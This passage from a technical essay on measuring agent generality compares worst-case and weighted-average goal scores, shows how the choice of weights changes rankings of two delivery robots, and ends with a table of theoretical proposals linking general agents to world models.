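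An average over web pages can mislead. An agent that handles 99 kinds of page perfectly but always fails on the log-in page has an average shortfall of 1 per cent, yet it fails every errand that requires an account. Averaging over errands instead of the steps within them avoids this problem.

A low average does limit how many goals an agent can do badly on. If the average shortfall over equally weighted goals is 0.001, at most 1 per cent of the goals can have a shortfall of 0.1 or more, since any larger share would push the average above 0.001. The average must be much lower to guarantee that no goal has a shortfall above 0.1. It must be at most 0.0001 for the 1,000 goals, and at most 10⁻³⁷ for the delivery robot's 10³⁶ goals of depth 3 and width two.

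A worst-case bound of 0.1 implies an average of at most 0.1, whatever weights the goals have. Theorems that assume only a low average therefore make a weaker assumption about the agent, provided that they use the same goals. Nayebi points out that his bound doesn't grow with the number of goals. This is because his average covers only the bets that test transition probabilities. For the delivery robot and 50 attempts, there are 4,080 of these bets.

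The worst case also has the practical advantage that adding copies of goals already in the test doesn't change it. Suppose the tester adds ten slight variations of the goal that the nearly perfect robot fails, and the robot fails those too. Its worst shortfall is still 1, but its average rises from 0.001 to 0.011. Adding 10,000 easy errands instead would lower the average to about 0.0001. Impossible goals also lower the average if the tester counts them as a shortfall of 0 because no agent could do better. Nayebi avoids this by considering only goals that some policy can achieve.

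A tester can also decline to combine scores. Lu and colleagues propose an audit that gives a separate verdict on each transition, so it can't rank two agents that pass on different transitions.

### Where the weights come from

Every average uses weights, and a plain average uses equal ones. If a share w of errands have no deadline and the rest have a deadline of 50 steps, robot A succeeds on a fraction 0.95w of all errands and robot B on 0.80. A is therefore better only if more than 84 per cent of errands have no deadline, and we can't determine what w should be from facts about the robots.

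Formulas can't all have equal weight, because there are infinitely many. Setting a maximum length makes equal weights possible, but most of the weight then goes to the longest formulas. Suppose the only subgoals are "eventually, be in this room" for each of the delivery robot's four rooms. There are 4 sequences of length one, 16 of length two and over a million of length ten. With a maximum length of ten, sequences of length ten make up 75 per cent of the total, and those of length five or less make up 0.1 per cent. A robot that was perfect on sequences up to length five but always failed on longer ones would have an average shortfall of 0.999.

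The imbalance is far greater with richer subgoals. According to the counts in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, each extra level of depth multiplies the number of goals of width two by 2^(2|S||A|). For the delivery robot, which has 20 state-action pairs, this factor is about a trillion, so the shorter goals hardly affect the average.

Imagine a robot whose success on a sequence is 0.95^n times the best possible, where n is the length. With a maximum length of 50, its average shortfall depends heavily on the weights:

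| Weights | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Equal for every sequence of four-room subgoals | 0.92 |
| Equal for every length | 0.65 |
| Halved with each extra subgoal | 0.10 |

In the full goal set of Richens and colleagues, "or" can join any number of sequences, so a goal drawn at random with equal weights contains about half of all possible sequences. For a robot in the mail room, 524,288 of the possible sequences consist of a single "now" subgoal that it can meet by waiting for one step. The probability that a random goal includes none of them is 2^(−524,288). A robot that waits once and then switches itself off would therefore satisfy practically every goal, and its equally weighted average score would be almost perfect. It would fail under a worst-case bound, because such a bound must hold for the hard goals however rare they are.

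One could give short formulas more weight, as Legg and Hutter do with simple environments, but the result would depend on the notation, much as theirs depends on the reference machine. Suppose a test consists of ◇delivered and "delivered within 50 steps", and each extra symbol halves a formula's weight. In plain LTL, the deadline formula takes about 150 symbols and has almost no weight, so robot A ranks first with a score of 0.95. In a language with an operator for "within 50 steps", the deadline formula might take three symbols, compared with two for ◇delivered. It would then get a third of the weight, lowering A's score to 0.63, and B would rank first with 0.80.

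Weights over reward functions raise the same problem, because the result of weighting them equally depends on how they are described. Suppose a tester gives both robots a reward of 1 for the delivery but doesn't want to commit to one discount factor, γ. If all discount factors between 0 and 1 are equally likely, A ranks first with a probability of about 0.2 per cent, because γ has to exceed 0.9982. The tester could just as well describe the same rewards by their horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. If all horizons from 1 to 1,000 steps are equally likely, A ranks first with a probability of 45 per cent.

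Normalising the rewards doesn't avoid choosing weights, because dividing each reward function by its range is itself a choice of weights. If a function has one very bad possible outcome, like the fire, its range is so large that after normalising it contributes almost nothing to the differences between ordinary robots' scores.

The most defensible weights come from a record of what people ask the agent to do. An average with these weights measures how useful the agent is to those people, which may not be a good measure of generality. If nine in ten requests are for the same delivery, a robot that can only make that delivery scores 0.9. A tester who wants to measure generality has to give some weight to goals that nobody has requested yet, and no record can determine how much.

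### The proposals side by side

The results in the last column depend on the choices in the columns before it, and on each proposal's assumptions about the environment.

| Proposal | What varies | Score on each case | How scores combine | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Goals up to depth n in one environment | Fraction of the best success probability | Worst case | The policy determines the transition probabilities, with an error of order 1/√n |
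| Cifuentes | The same goals, or only those of width two | Fraction of the best success probability | Worst case | The result extends to random policies and hidden states if δ is below 1/2; with width two and a deterministic policy, the error is of order (log n)/n |
| Lu and colleagues | Bets on one transition at a time | Fraction of the best success probability | Worst case for each transition, with no overall score | Certified transitions have an error of order 1/n plus a term of order δ |
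| Khetarpal and colleagues | Tasks in one environment | Regret in success probability | A small share of tasks may miss the bound | The policy determines a partial model, if mistakes are independent |
| Nayebi | Bets on transitions or future observations | Fraction of the best success probability | Average with stated weights | A low average shortfall limits the average error of the agent's predictions |
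| Richens and Everitt | Changes to the environment, with one utility function | Regret in expected utility | Worst case | The agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model |
| Yamin and colleagues | Goals and environments, where the agent must infer the environment | Regret in discounted reward | Worst case | The agent's memory must distinguish environments that require different actions |
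| Legg and Hutter | Every computable environment with bounded total reward | Expected total reward | Average weighted by simplicity | AIXI has the highest score; rankings depend on the reference machine |
| Turner and colleagues | Reward functions in one environment | Best achievable discounted reward | Average over a chosen distribution | States with more options have at least as much POWER for most distributions; the measure does not cover skill |
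| Kosoy's ADAM | Utility functions and priors that might explain the agent | Length of the shortest program that does as well, minus the length of the goal's description | The best explanation counts | Changing the reference machine shifts scores by a bounded number of bits |
| Guo and colleagues | Formulas not used in training | Share of runs that succeed | Average over groups of four formulas | Measured success of 95 to 99 per cent in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv with the simple robot, and no bound for other formulas |
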